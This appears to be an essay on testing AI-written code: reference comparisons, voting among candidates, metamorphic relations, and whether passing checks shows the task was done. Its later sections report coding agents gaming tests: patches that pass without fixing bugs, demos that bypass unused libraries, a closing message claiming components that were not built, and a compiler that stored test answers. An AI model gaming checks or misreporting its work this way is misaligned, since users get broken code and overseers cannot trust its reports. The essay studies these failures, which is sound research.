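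Regehr then ran YARPGen himself. He shrank each failing program to a few lines and gave it to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with the established compilers GCC and LLVM as references. One shrunken program did little more than divide 3,357,492,005 by 3 and print the answer. After Codex had fixed 11 bugs, about 200,000 tests each from YARPGen and Csmith found no more wrong code.

If the tests are independent, 200,000 passes in a row make it likely that the compiler now fails on fewer than about one in 67,000 such programs. That is a large improvement on 14 in 101, but it applies only to the parts of C that the two tools generate. Regehr has no doubt that the compiler has more bugs outside them. He describes the 11 bugs as fairly basic, mostly the kind someone would introduce by implementing C without reading the standard carefully. He had thought it quite possible that the compiler was too specialised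 to its original tests ever to handle C in general, but this turned out not to be true.

One repair went badly wrong because the shrinking process had produced a program with undefined behaviour, which has no correct result for Codex to match. Regehr spotted the mistake because he knows C well, and he threw Codex's work away. An automated system would have needed a check for undefined behaviour, like McKeeman's.

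### Comparing agents' patches with the developers' own

Each task in SWE-bench Verified also comes with a reference, the fix that the project's developers wrote. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) used these fixes to examine patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. They studied three agents, CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands, but do not name the agents' models. All three agents date from March 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

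SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. As a first, simpler check, Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests on the patches that had passed, and an average of 7.8% of those patches failed.

Wang and colleagues then built PatchDiff to look for differences that the developers' tests had missed. It traces which functions lead to the changed code and gives both patches to a language model, gpt-4o-mini, which tries to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each successful test 20 times under each patch to remove tests whose results vary by chance. It found a difference in 29.6% of the passing patches. On a subset of 133 patches, PatchDiff found differences in 56, while two general-purpose test generators found none.

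The 29.6% includes correct patches as well as wrong ones. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the bug report did not say which behaviour the developers wanted. If a benchmark rejected every patch that differed from the developers' fix, between 5% and 71% of its rejections could therefore be mistaken, depending on how many of the undecided patches were acceptable. They estimate from the 22 wrong patches and those that failed the wider tests that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by roughly six percentage points.

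One clearly wrong patch was for the mathematics library SymPy, which rejected certain points because it mistakenly detected imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the detection. CodeStory's patch instead skipped the check in that setting, which removed the error message but also allowed points that really did have imaginary coordinates. Half of the 22 wrong patches passed every test the developers had written, so the comparison found faults that those tests missed.

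A patch for the plotting library Matplotlib shows why so many cases were undecidable. Users could not save certain figures to a file because one part, the canvas, could not be saved. The only requirement in the bug report was that saving should work. The developers' fix recovers the canvas when the user reloads the figure, while CodeStory's patch leaves it empty, which Wang and colleagues call a common way to handle such bugs.

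### When the reference is wrong or says too much

The most obvious objection is that the reference may have bugs, in which case the comparison will reject any program that does not copy them. For example, most of the bugs McKeeman's tests exposed were in the comparison compilers rather than in Digital's own.

McKeeman replies that copying the old behaviour is sometimes what the user needs. When a company replaces a compiler, its customers have programs that work with the old one, so he recommends flagging every result that disagrees with the old compiler, "correct or not". This makes sense for a replacement but is much less convincing for a bug fix, where the old version is by definition wrong, at least about the bug.

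He also says that recording a wrong output as the expected answer does no harm, because if a later version gives a different answer, either the old or the new one is wrong and the developers can investigate. This argument holds only if someone does investigate. If a developer uses the comparison to choose among a model's programs or to calculate a reward, a program that differs from the reference is rejected or given a lower reward, even if it is correct. Adding more references helps a little, since a correct program will then disagree with all of them only if they share a fault.

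A reference with no bugs can still mislead, because it has to do something in every case, including those the user does not care about. A stable sort must put ties in some order, and the developers' Matplotlib fix had to do something with the canvas. The comparison cannot distinguish these choices from the behaviour the user asked for. The method gives an answer where the specification gives none, which is its main strength but also causes many of its false rejections. A tester can loosen the comparison rule, but only for differences she knows to be unimportant, and Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the differences mattered for two-thirds of the patches they read.

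A reference implementation is most useful when the user wants the new code to behave the same way as the reference, as with a translation, a faster version of existing code, or a compiler for an established language. It is less useful for a bug fix, where the user wants the same behaviour everywhere except at the bug.

### Agreement among several candidates

New software usually has no reference implementation. Sometimes a tester can write a slow, simple version first, but for many requests that would be as much work as writing the program itself. Another option is to have a model write many candidate programs and compare them with each other.

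Two systems from 2022 made this approach well known. DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote very large numbers of programs for each contest problem and discarded those that failed the problem's examples. It ran the rest on new inputs and grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It then submitted one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten in all. CodeT, from researchers at Microsoft, had the model write tests as well as programs. It grouped programs that passed the same tests and scored each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they passed. Both systems assume that correct programs behave alike and that wrong programs tend to fail in different ways.

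*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) recounts a 1978 proposal for having separate teams write several versions of a program and choosing each answer by a vote among the versions. N versions cost about N times as much as one, so interest came mostly from people working on safety-critical systems. People are trying the idea again now that language models have made programs cheap to write.

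Voting works well if the versions fail independently. Suppose that three programs each fail on 1% of inputs. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.03%, with p = 0.01

Suppose instead that half of each program's failures occur on the same difficult inputs. All three then fail together on 0.5% of inputs, about 17 times as often. If they also give the same wrong answer, that answer will win the vote.

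Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million random inputs. The programs were extremely reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. The engineer Jack Ganssle quotes their conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level" for this particular problem. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. They advised developers to use the method with care and allow for shared errors when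 estimating its reliability.

One experiment on one problem cannot show how often today's models make the same mistakes. But those 27 programs had different authors, while candidates from a single model share the same training, so the candidates' mistakes are probably more alike. Training can also undermine comparison with an outside reference, because the comparison will not reveal a fault that the model learned from that reference. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a critic who points out that the agents had trained on the same kind of code they were asked to reproduce.

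Candidates can also agree because they read an unclear request in the same way. Suppose a shop wants a program that takes 20% off and then applies a £5 voucher, but the request is only "20% off and a £5 voucher". A £50 basket costs £35 if the percentage comes off first and £36 if the voucher does. If seven of ten candidates deduct the voucher first, the majority answer will be £36. The shop's old pricing program, if it had one, would have returned £35.

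## The case for relations between a program's own outputs

Suppose the shop has no old pricing program, and its owner has never worked out what a £50 basket should cost. She can still say that a £5 voucher must take £5 off what the customer pays. A tester can run a candidate program on the basket without the voucher, which gives £40, and then run it again with the voucher. A program that deducts the voucher before the percentage discount gives £36, only £4 less, so it fails even if seven of ten candidates agree with it. A program that applies the percentage discount first gives £35 and passes.

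A metamorphic test checks a relation between a program's own outputs. The case for it is that people who can't give the right answer for any input can often say how two answers must be related. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the method in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) for programs whose outputs are too hard to check directly, such as one that finds the shortest path through a large network.

Testers usually set a passing test aside, but Chen and colleagues used its input and output to build new tests for faults it might have missed. One of their examples is a faulty program for solving linear equations. It solved a set of three equations correctly, so substituting the answer back into the equations would not have exposed the fault. When they swapped two of the equations, the program reported no solution.

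### From a source input to a verdict

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, give a formal definition. Let f be the function that the program is meant to compute, with inputs in X and outputs in Y. A metamorphic relation is a relation R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, with n ≥ 2, such that

R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

holds for a correct program. The tester chooses the first few inputs, called source inputs, and constructs the rest, called follow-up inputs, from them and sometimes from their outputs. Most relations fit the simpler form Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ. In the voucher example, Rᵢ is that x₂ is the basket x₁ with a voucher added, and Rₒ is that f(x₂) = f(x₁) − 5. The relation also needs a precondition, because a voucher can't take £5 off a basket that costs £3.

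A program that violates a valid relation is incorrect. Satisfying the relation is usually not enough to establish correctness, because it shows only that the program's outputs are consistent with each other.

Chen and colleagues' shortest-path example has a planted fault. When the program finds a second route to a place, it should keep the shorter distance, but the faulty version always keeps the newer one. Suppose roads join three towns, with 1 km from A to B, 3 km from A to C, and 5 km from B to C.

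1. The source input is a trip from A to C. The program records 3 km for the direct road, then looks at routes through B, the nearest town. It finds one of 1 + 5 = 6 km, overwrites the 3 with a 6, and reports 6 km.
2. The follow-up input is the trip from C to A. A is the nearest town to C, so the program reports 3 km before it overwrites anything.
3. Traffic can use the roads in both directions, so the two distances should be equal. They are not, so the program fails.

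The tester did not need to know that 3 km is correct, but she could not tell from the test which of the two answers was wrong.

A second relation uses the output of the first run. The program reported a route through B, so the distances from A to B and from B to C should add up to 6 km. The program gives 1 km and 4 km, so it fails this test as well.

### Testing a compiler against itself

Instead of comparing two compilers, as Csmith's users do, Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, compared the results of compiling two programs that should behave alike. They call programs P and Q equivalent modulo a set of inputs I if

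P(i) = Q(i) for every i ∈ I

Programs P and Q agree on I but may behave differently on any other input. If a compiler works correctly, the compiled versions of P and Q must also agree on I.

Their tool, Orion, first compiles P with optimisations off, runs it on I, and records its output and which lines ran. It then makes Q by randomly deleting some of the lines that did not run. These lines did not affect the output, so Q should print the same output on I. Orion compiles Q at several optimisation levels and reports a bug if any version's output differs from the recorded one.

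Deleting lines that a given input never runs can expose a compiler bug. The compiler has to produce code that works for every input, so those lines affect how it optimises the rest. In one case, Orion deleted several such lines from a function in GCC's own test suite. The function became short enough for Clang, LLVM's C compiler, to copy it into the place that called it. This made two optimisations interact incorrectly, and Clang produced wrong code. Every compiler Le and colleagues tried had handled the original program correctly.

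In eleven months they filed 195 bug reports for GCC and LLVM. Developers confirmed 147 of these as separate bugs and had fixed 110 by March 2014. Of the 147, 95 made the compiler produce wrong code, and the rest were crashes or performance problems. None of the original programs had triggered a bug before Orion changed them.

All but four of the reports started from programs that Csmith, an existing generator, had produced. Orion still found about as many wrong-code bugs in GCC as Csmith had found in several years, after the developers had fixed many of those. It also avoids a common cause of false rejection, because removing code that never runs can't introduce undefined behaviour.

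Later tools made more elaborate changes. *Finding Deep Compiler Bugs via Guided Stochastic Program Mutation* (Le, Sun and Su, 2015) reported 72 new bugs in 19 months. *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation* (Sun, Le and Su, 2016) described a tool that also changes lines that do run. It found 168 confirmed bugs in 13 months.

### Programs that are consistently wrong

Metamorphic tests can miss a program that is consistently wrong. A route program that always returns zero passes both tests above, because 0 = 0 and 0 + 0 = 0. The program that returned an empty list passed the shuffling test for the same reason. This is especially worrying if a developer rewards a model for consistency, since a program that returns a constant is very easy to write.

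A program's outputs can also be consistent because it computes a different quantity from the intended one. Suppose it returns the smallest number of roads needed to travel between two places, instead of the shortest distance. That number is the same in both directions and adds up along the route, so the program passes both tests on every map.

Adding relations can expose more faults. If every road becomes twice as long, every distance should double, and the road-counting program fails this test. However, the program that always returns zero still passes, and so does one that doubles every correct distance. In general, a relation that still holds when all the outputs are multiplied by some factor can't reveal that they are all too large by that factor. A single fixed example catches all three faulty programs, because on a map with one 5 km road they return 1, 0 and 10 instead of 5. It therefore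 makes sense to combine a few known answers with relations that extend the testing to other inputs.

The opposite problem is an invalid relation, which rejects correct programs. Chen and colleagues point out that the distance from A to C need not equal the distance from C to A if some streets are one-way. Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, suggest that a navigation app's route should get shorter when the destination moves closer. But the route to a place that is closer in a straight line may be longer if the place is across a river with no bridge nearby.

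Mistakes like this are common in tests of language tasks, where changing a word can change the meaning of a sentence. Terragni reports that his group examined 937 violations by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults. He expects fewer false alarms with code because its outputs are easier to compare.

Chen and colleagues accepted that finding relations generally requires knowledge of the subject. A natural response is to derive relations from the subject's mathematics, which can prove them valid, and to use many of them together.

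### Provable relations for optimisation programs

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, do this for optimisation programs, which are used to find the best plan, such as the cheapest way to deliver goods. Each program lists the quantities to choose, the limits on them, and the cost or profit to optimise, and a standard solver finds the best plan. When a language model writes the program from a description, it may omit or reverse a limit, and the solver will often still return a plan.

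In one of Li and Hai's examples, a bakery decides which of three depots to open and how many crates to send from each depot to four stores. Each number in the description has a role. For example, the Brook depot has a capacity of 190 crates, and one store has a requirement of 110. These roles determine how the lowest possible cost should respond when a tester changes a number and runs the solver again:

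- Sensitivity analysis, the study of how the best result changes with the data, gives the direction. Raising a capacity can't increase the lowest cost, because every plan that was possible before is still possible. Raising a requirement can't reduce it.
- Duality gives the shape. If the costs and limits are linear and fractions are allowed, duality expresses the lowest cost v as the maximum of a set of straight-line functions of a limit b. Such a maximum can't curve downwards, so v(b) ≤ ½[v(b − δ) + v(b + δ)].
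- Symmetry means that if two products are interchangeable, swapping all their numbers must leave the cost unchanged.
- Extreme values give exact results. Making an activity expensive enough must have the same effect as forbidding it. If every requirement is zero and all costs depend on quantities, the lowest cost must be zero.

Li and Hai prove that a program passes all these tests if it uses every number in its stated role. They tried the tests on 326 correct programs with human-labelled roles, and none failed. Their version of an earlier method wrongly flagged 54.9% of the same programs. That method divides a capacity by 1,000 and flags the program if the best result changes by less than 5%. The bakery's cheapest plan leaves the Aston depot closed, so reducing Aston's capacity does not change the cost, and the method flags a correct program.

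Li and Hai then planted one fault at a time in the correct programs, making 6,947 mutants of 11 kinds. Confirming that some of the tests are valid requires a complete human-written version of the program, so they measured detection with and without that version.

| Planted fault | Caught with a human-written reference | Caught without one |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
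| A limit points the wrong way | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| A limit's number is fixed in the code | 60.8% | 37.5% |
| A cost or profit is missing from the total | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| A limit is missing | 42.9% | 0% |
| Two limits have each other's numbers | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| Another number is fixed in the code | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| One number is ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Two activities' numbers are swapped within a limit | 27.1% | 26.8% |
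| The total cost or profit is doubled | 0% | 0% |
| An extra limit never affects the result | 0% | 0% |

With the reference, the tests caught 56.1% of the mutants in the five classes Li and Hai call core. Across all 11 kinds of mutant, they caught 44.5% with the reference and 29.2% without it. For a user who has only a description, 29.2% is the relevant figure.

Li and Hai had predicted the two rows of zeros. Doubling the total cost is harmless because the same plan is still the cheapest. No test can detect an extra limit that has no effect on any of the inputs it tries. They also proved that a fault that makes a number ten times too large will pass every test that changes only that number, since the cost still moves in the right direction. Swapping the numbers of two interchangeable products can reveal the fault, and this swap caught nearly all the mutants of that kind that the tests detected.

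Constant outputs are a problem here too. If a number is fixed in the code, changing it in the description has no effect, and the directional tests still pass because they allow the cost to stay the same. Li and Hai therefore also test extreme values.

The missing limits are probably the most serious gap for a user. Without a reference, nothing in the program conflicts with the omission. In the bakery example, Li and Hai deleted the rule that Brook must be open before it can ship. The lowest cost fell from $2,760 to $2,150, a drop of exactly the $610 it costs to open Brook, and the program still passed every test. Their software separately rejects programs that leave out a number from the description, but the missing rule was not tied to any of those numbers.

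The tests did catch some faults that a fixed example would have missed. Excluding mutants with either of the last two faults in the table or a number ten times too large, 1,321 mutants still gave the correct optimal value for the original data. The relations caught 40.4% of these, again with the reference available.

The proofs also assume that the roles are right. On one benchmark, when a language model extracted the roles from the description, the tests flagged 155 of the 562 programs that had produced the correct value. Li and Hai reviewed all 155 and judged that 119 matched the description. In many of these cases, the language model had given a number the wrong role, for example by calling an amount per unit a requirement. Skipping tests where the assigned role conflicted with the program's use of the number cut the number of flagged programs with correct values from 155 to 13, but it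 also reduced the share of wrong programs caught from 27.6% to 15.9%.

On a mixed set of 132 mutants and 60 correct programs, the relations caught 47.7% of the mutants with no false alarms. A majority vote of five verdicts from a language model judge, DeepSeek-V4-flash, caught 93.2% but also wrongly flagged 11.7% of the correct programs. Li and Hai suggest using both and treating the judge's verdicts as advice. This seems sensible, since a failed relation identifies a specific number and the effect it should have had.

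### Rewording the task

Many programs have no comparable theory behind them. Wang and Zhu avoided having to find new relations for each program by using one relation for every task: a model given descriptions with the same meaning should write programs that behave the same way. Their system has the model reword a description five times and write a program for each version. It runs these programs and the original program on 20 generated inputs, and flags the original if more than half of the others give a different output on at least one input.

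An early version of GPT-4 got 24 of the 164 problems in HumanEval wrong. The system flagged 18 of those 24 incorrect programs, along with 12 correct ones. Using the original wording all five times caught 14, so rewording seemed to help, but a difference of four programs is weak evidence.

One mistake involved a task to remove all elements that occur more than once, which turns 1, 2, 2, 3 into 1, 3. The rewordings asked for the removal of "duplicate" or "repeating" numbers, which could mean keeping one copy of each and returning 1, 2, 3. They were so alike that programs based on the wrong reading could outvote a correct one. Similarly, faults were missed because the rewordings stayed so close to the original that all the programs shared the same misreading. Rewording "20% off and a £5 voucher" would not help the shop either if every version left the order unclear.

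*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) measures how often two programs that a model writes for the same task behave differently, without rewording the task. This measure ranked 16 models in nearly the same order as their success rates on tests (ρ ≥ 0.92), without using any correct answers. That is good evidence that it can compare models, but not that it can judge a particular program. The measure also assumes that if two programs behave differently, at least one is wrong, which is false when a task has several acceptable answers, as the sorting task does when there are ties.

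*Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) compares a program with one for a related task, such as its inverse. Let p(x, y) be the set of acceptable outputs for the inputs x and y, and let q(z, y) be the set of values of x that could have produced the output z. The two programs should satisfy

z ∈ p(x, y) ⇔ x ∈ q(z, y)

For example, if one program takes 20% off £50 and returns £40, the other, given £40, should include £50 among the possible original prices. The two programs do different calculations, so they are less likely to contain matching coding errors, but a misunderstanding of the request could still affect both.

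### Round trips between code and description

A similar check, from *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (2024), has a model describe a piece of code and then write new code from the description. The evaluator compares the new code with the original, for instance by running unit tests on it. A weak measure of similarity may give arbitrary results, according to the paper.

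A round trip can also fail because the model carrying it out makes a mistake. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) tested whether models could work out a program's output and then recover the original input from it. The models lost information or invented details, and fine-tuning and self-reflection did not fully solve the problem. A developer who treats every failed round trip as a fault in the code will therefore reject some correct programs.

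A successful round trip can also be misleading. Program C in the sorting example keeps only the first record with each key. If a model describes this accurately and writes a new program from the description, the round trip succeeds, but the new program loses the same records. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that round trips are not always a reliable guide to whether the first translation was correct. Comparing the description with what the user asked for is more useful. A tool called Claimcheck does something similar by translating formally proved statements about programs back into ordinary language to look for differences between what someone has proved and what they intended.

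## The case that passing a check is not doing the task

When a faulty program passes a check, testers usually add a property, a relation or a better generator. Sceptics doubt that this can ever be enough, because a check covers only the behaviour it runs, and an agent that can see the results will work towards passing. If the tester strengthens the check, the agent works towards passing the stronger version, which leaves a different gap between passing the check and doing the task.

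A patch can pass a test without fixing the bug. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a bug in the web framework Django, in a wrapper around an output stream. Programs often hold output back and send it in batches. Calling `flush` should send it immediately, but the wrapper's `flush` did nothing. The official test writes some text, calls `flush`, writes again, and checks whether the underlying stream was flushed at any point. In two runs, a Qwen model wrote the same patch, which flushes the stream on every write. The test passes, but calling `flush` on the wrapper still does nothing. The patch also causes a crash when writing to a stream that has no `flush`, which worked before.

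### How optimisation separates a check from its purpose

The sceptics' argument is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this happens in training. At first, higher scores go with better work, but as optimisation continues, the model moves towards unusual outputs, where the score depends mostly on superficial features. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that developers cannot predict the point at which the measure will fail, because they would need a mathematical statement of the true goal.

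Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a version of the claim. They adapt a 1991 economic model of workers who neglect whatever their employer can't easily measure. Suppose the user cares about N aspects of a program and gives aspect i the weight wᵢ. The check measures only K of them, with weights rᵢ. The agent has a fixed amount of effort and divides it as if the weights were

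- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for an aspect the check measures
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an aspect it does not

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the check, rather than the user's own aims, drives the agent's behaviour. If extra effort on each aspect brings diminishing returns, the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured aspects, and the user gets a worse program than the same effort could have produced.

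For example, suppose a user cares equally about a program's behaviour and whether other developers can reuse its code, but the check measures only behaviour. Let all the weights be 1 and let quality be the square root of effort, so that the agent's effort on each goal is proportional to the square of its weight. The user would want an even split. With λ = 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5, so it spends 80% of its effort on behaviour. With λ = 0.9, it spends 99%.

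A tester could fix this example by measuring reusability too, but the proof would still apply if any other aspect remained unmeasured, which is the sceptics' point about better checks. However, the proof doesn't set a minimum size for the loss, which might be trivial. It also compares the agent with an ideal one that shares all the user's aims, not with an agent that has no check. In practice, an agent can learn from tests what it got wrong, and the model omits this benefit. I think the proof therefore supports the claim that some gap will remain, but not that passing a check means little.

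### Rebuilding a table under 222 tests

In *Building to the Test*, Microsoft researchers Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) looked for the gap between passing a check and doing the task in a setting where the tests were fair. They gave coding agents a working data table from the company's Fluent UI library and had them rebuild it, moving it from React to Angular, both frameworks for building web pages. They asked for the table to be built as a library of reusable components, "not as monolithic demos", and told the agents to treat the original's behaviour as the specification.

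The check was a set of 222 differential tests. Each operates a web page in a browser and checks that one behaviour matches the original, such as the sort arrow moving to the column a user clicks. Components are visible only when a page displays them, so the tests need a demo page that uses the library. The agents could not read the tests' code, but when they had access to the tests, they could run them and see each test's name and whether it passed.

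The agents were two versions of GitHub's Copilot CLI, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each ran three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. The agent either had no access to the tests, had access with a warning to use them as "a development aid, not as the goal", or had access without the warning.

| Agent | Access to the tests | Scores out of 222 | Parts of the library unused or missing, out of four |
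|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | With the warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Without the warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without access, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. They checked their work with their own unit tests, which did not cover behaviour that depends on clicking and dragging. With access, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The exception was a GPT-5.5 run that opened the test tool's help page but never ran the tests, and finished after about nine minutes with a library that scored 161.

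The last column comes from an audit of the code. Ma and colleagues examined the four parts of the table that keep state: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each part, they checked whether the library had code to store and update that state, and whether the demo called it. They classed the part as unused if the library had such code but the demo never called it, and as missing if the library had no such code or only drew the controls on the screen. In both cases the demo contained its own version of the behaviour.

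Seven of the 12 runs with access had at least one unused or missing part, with 12 unused and eight missing in total. One GPT-5.5 run put everything in a single 1,758-line file with no library, but its closing message listed "standalone table primitives" among the things it had built.

Ma and colleagues confirmed the audit by ablation. They disabled the main method in a part of the library and reran the tests for that part. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed because the demo used its own code instead of the resizing library. The same change to a Claude library that the demo did use made 12 of the 29 tests fail. Disabling each of the 12 unused parts left the test results unchanged, which in mutation testing would make each disabled version a surviving mutant. Disabling each of the three used parts they tried caused failures.

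The ablation shows that a score of 222 is no evidence of whether the unused code works. Ma and colleagues scored those runs only through the agents' own demos, so some of the unused libraries may work. The eight missing parts are clearer failures, because a developer would have nothing to reuse.

### Why Ma and colleagues do not call this reward hacking

Reward hacking usually means exploiting a flaw in the score, and Ma and colleagues argue that this score had none. A correct rebuild would pass every test, as the React original does, and the demo did have the behaviour that the tests confirmed. The agents could not copy answers from the tests' code, and the instructions always named the library as the goal. The problem was that passing the tests did not constrain where the working code should be. Ma and colleagues call this "building to the test".

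They are not entirely consistent about it. When they discuss motives, they favour the view that an agent that copies behaviour into the demo is "gaming a proxy it knows to be a proxy", which sounds a lot like reward hacking. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) has a more useful term, "unearned passes", which also covers cases that fall short of confirmed reward hacking.

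The result matters because the usual repairs to a check would not have helped, since the tests had no leaked answers to remove and no wrong expectations to correct. The same thing could happen with any otherwise sound behavioural check that reaches the requested code through something else the agent wrote. Suppose a user asks for a reusable sorting function, and a property-based test sorts lists through a web page the agent also built. If the page does its own sorting, the test will pass on a million random lists even if the function is empty. A test that calls the function directly does not have this problem.

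The study also covers only one task, two agents and three runs for each agent in each condition, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. The instructions without the warning may have encouraged the failure, since they listed using the test tool ("Use 'wild-test' to verify") under the heading "Your goal". But GPT-5.5 also built to the test in both runs where it received the warning and used the tests.

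The comparison with the runs without access is weaker than it looks in the table. None of those runs delivered a demo that the tests could operate, so Ma and colleagues wrote one for each library and connected it to the library's code. This meant that no library in those runs could go unused. One of the libraries also had no arrow-key navigation of its own, which seems to fit the audit's definition of a missing part, although the table lists that library as fine.

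Access to the tests also helped. In four of the six Claude runs with access, the demo used the library throughout and passed all 222 tests, the best results in the study. Claude's best score without access was 189. The runs with access had a smaller drawback, which Wang and Huang's model would predict. All three Claude runs without access included the file needed to publish the library and 10 or 11 files of the agent's own tests, but none of the six runs with access included either.

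### Visible tests and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure the gap across 30 programs that agents build from scratch. The reference implementations range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each program, the agent receives a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each covering one feature. The benchmark then runs the agent's program on an average of 93 held-out tests that combine the same features. In a database task, for instance, some visible tests join two tables and others group rows, while a held-out test may do both in one query. The reference implementations pass both sets of tests.

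Zhao and colleagues define the gap as

Δ = s_visible − s_held-out

where each s is the share of tests passed. Nearly all the agents came close to a perfect visible score, but their held-out scores varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, tended to have smaller gaps, so newer models may do better, but even the strongest models tested had some gap.

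The 90th percentile of the gap also rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference implementation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length only roughly predicts the gap, though, with an R² of 0.21.

Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a join.

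The clearest example of optimisation going wrong came from a search over several versions of a C compiler. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search selected a version that had stored the answers to the visible tests, and so passed 97% of those but none of the held-out ones. A search that keeps whichever version scores highest on the visible tests will select this one, whether or not anyone intended to cheat.

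Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap", but that name is too strong, because tests that combine features are harder to pass even for a program that nobody has fitted to the visible tests. If each feature works 95% of the time and failures are independent, a test of one feature passes 95% of the time, but a test that needs five features passes only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. This 18-point gap appears without any reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking emerges in training, also warns that failing hidden tests after passing visible ones is not enough to establish reward hacking.

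Carlini's C compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, although his agents never worked against either set. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs, which a C compiler should reject. For example, Carlini's accepted a program that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The main test suite used to develop the compiler contains only valid programs. The random programs from Csmith and YARPGen that Regehr used later are also all valid, so running 200,000 more would not have exposed the fault. This supports the sceptics' claim that a check covers only what it runs, but it is not evidence of gaming.

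The most direct evidence on whether better checks close the gap is mixed. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features and left the held-out tests unchanged. On one database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, although that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about nine points. On the C compiler task the gap rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that richer tests help an agent that could do the work but had no signal to do it, but can widen the gap when the features are hard to combine.

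### What stronger checks would have caught

People who favour stronger checks can reply that somebody should have written a test for each of these failures, and they can cite some good results. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) added a review of task quality and monitoring of agents' behaviour to ordinary tests. The share of tasks that agents solved by illegitimate means, such as looking up the original fix, fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. But the paper also concludes that no fixed reward will stay effective as models improve.

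The obvious improvement to the Angular study is to test the library directly, through a demo that the agent did not write. This would have exposed all eight missing parts, because there would have been no code to connect. It would also have shown whether the 12 unused parts worked. It would not have revealed that the publication file and unit tests were missing.

Direct testing is hard when the agent chooses how other programs call its code. Ma and colleagues had to write a different demo for each library in the runs without access, and the demos ranged from 1,240 to 3,392 lines. One demo accidentally supplied navigation behaviour that the library lacked, and removing that behaviour lowered the run's score from 170 to 148. A tester could avoid writing separate demos by fixing the names and inputs of every component in advance, but she would have to include them in the task description, or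 her tests would reject correct libraries that use other names.

Hidden tests exposed the compiler that stored its answers and the database whose features did not work together, but they would have helped much less with the Angular table. More hidden tests of the table would have run through the same demo, which behaved correctly. They could have revealed faults in the demo's copy of the behaviour, but not that the library behind it was empty.

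A more ambitious approach is to write new tests after seeing each program, so that the agent has no fixed set to work towards. In *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one model compares a patch with the task description, looks for requirements the patch may violate, and writes tests for them. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the patch fails it. A second model then rejects any test for behaviour that the description does not require. This addresses a problem Wang, Pradel and Liu had with SWE-bench patches, where a difference from the developers' fix was often neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

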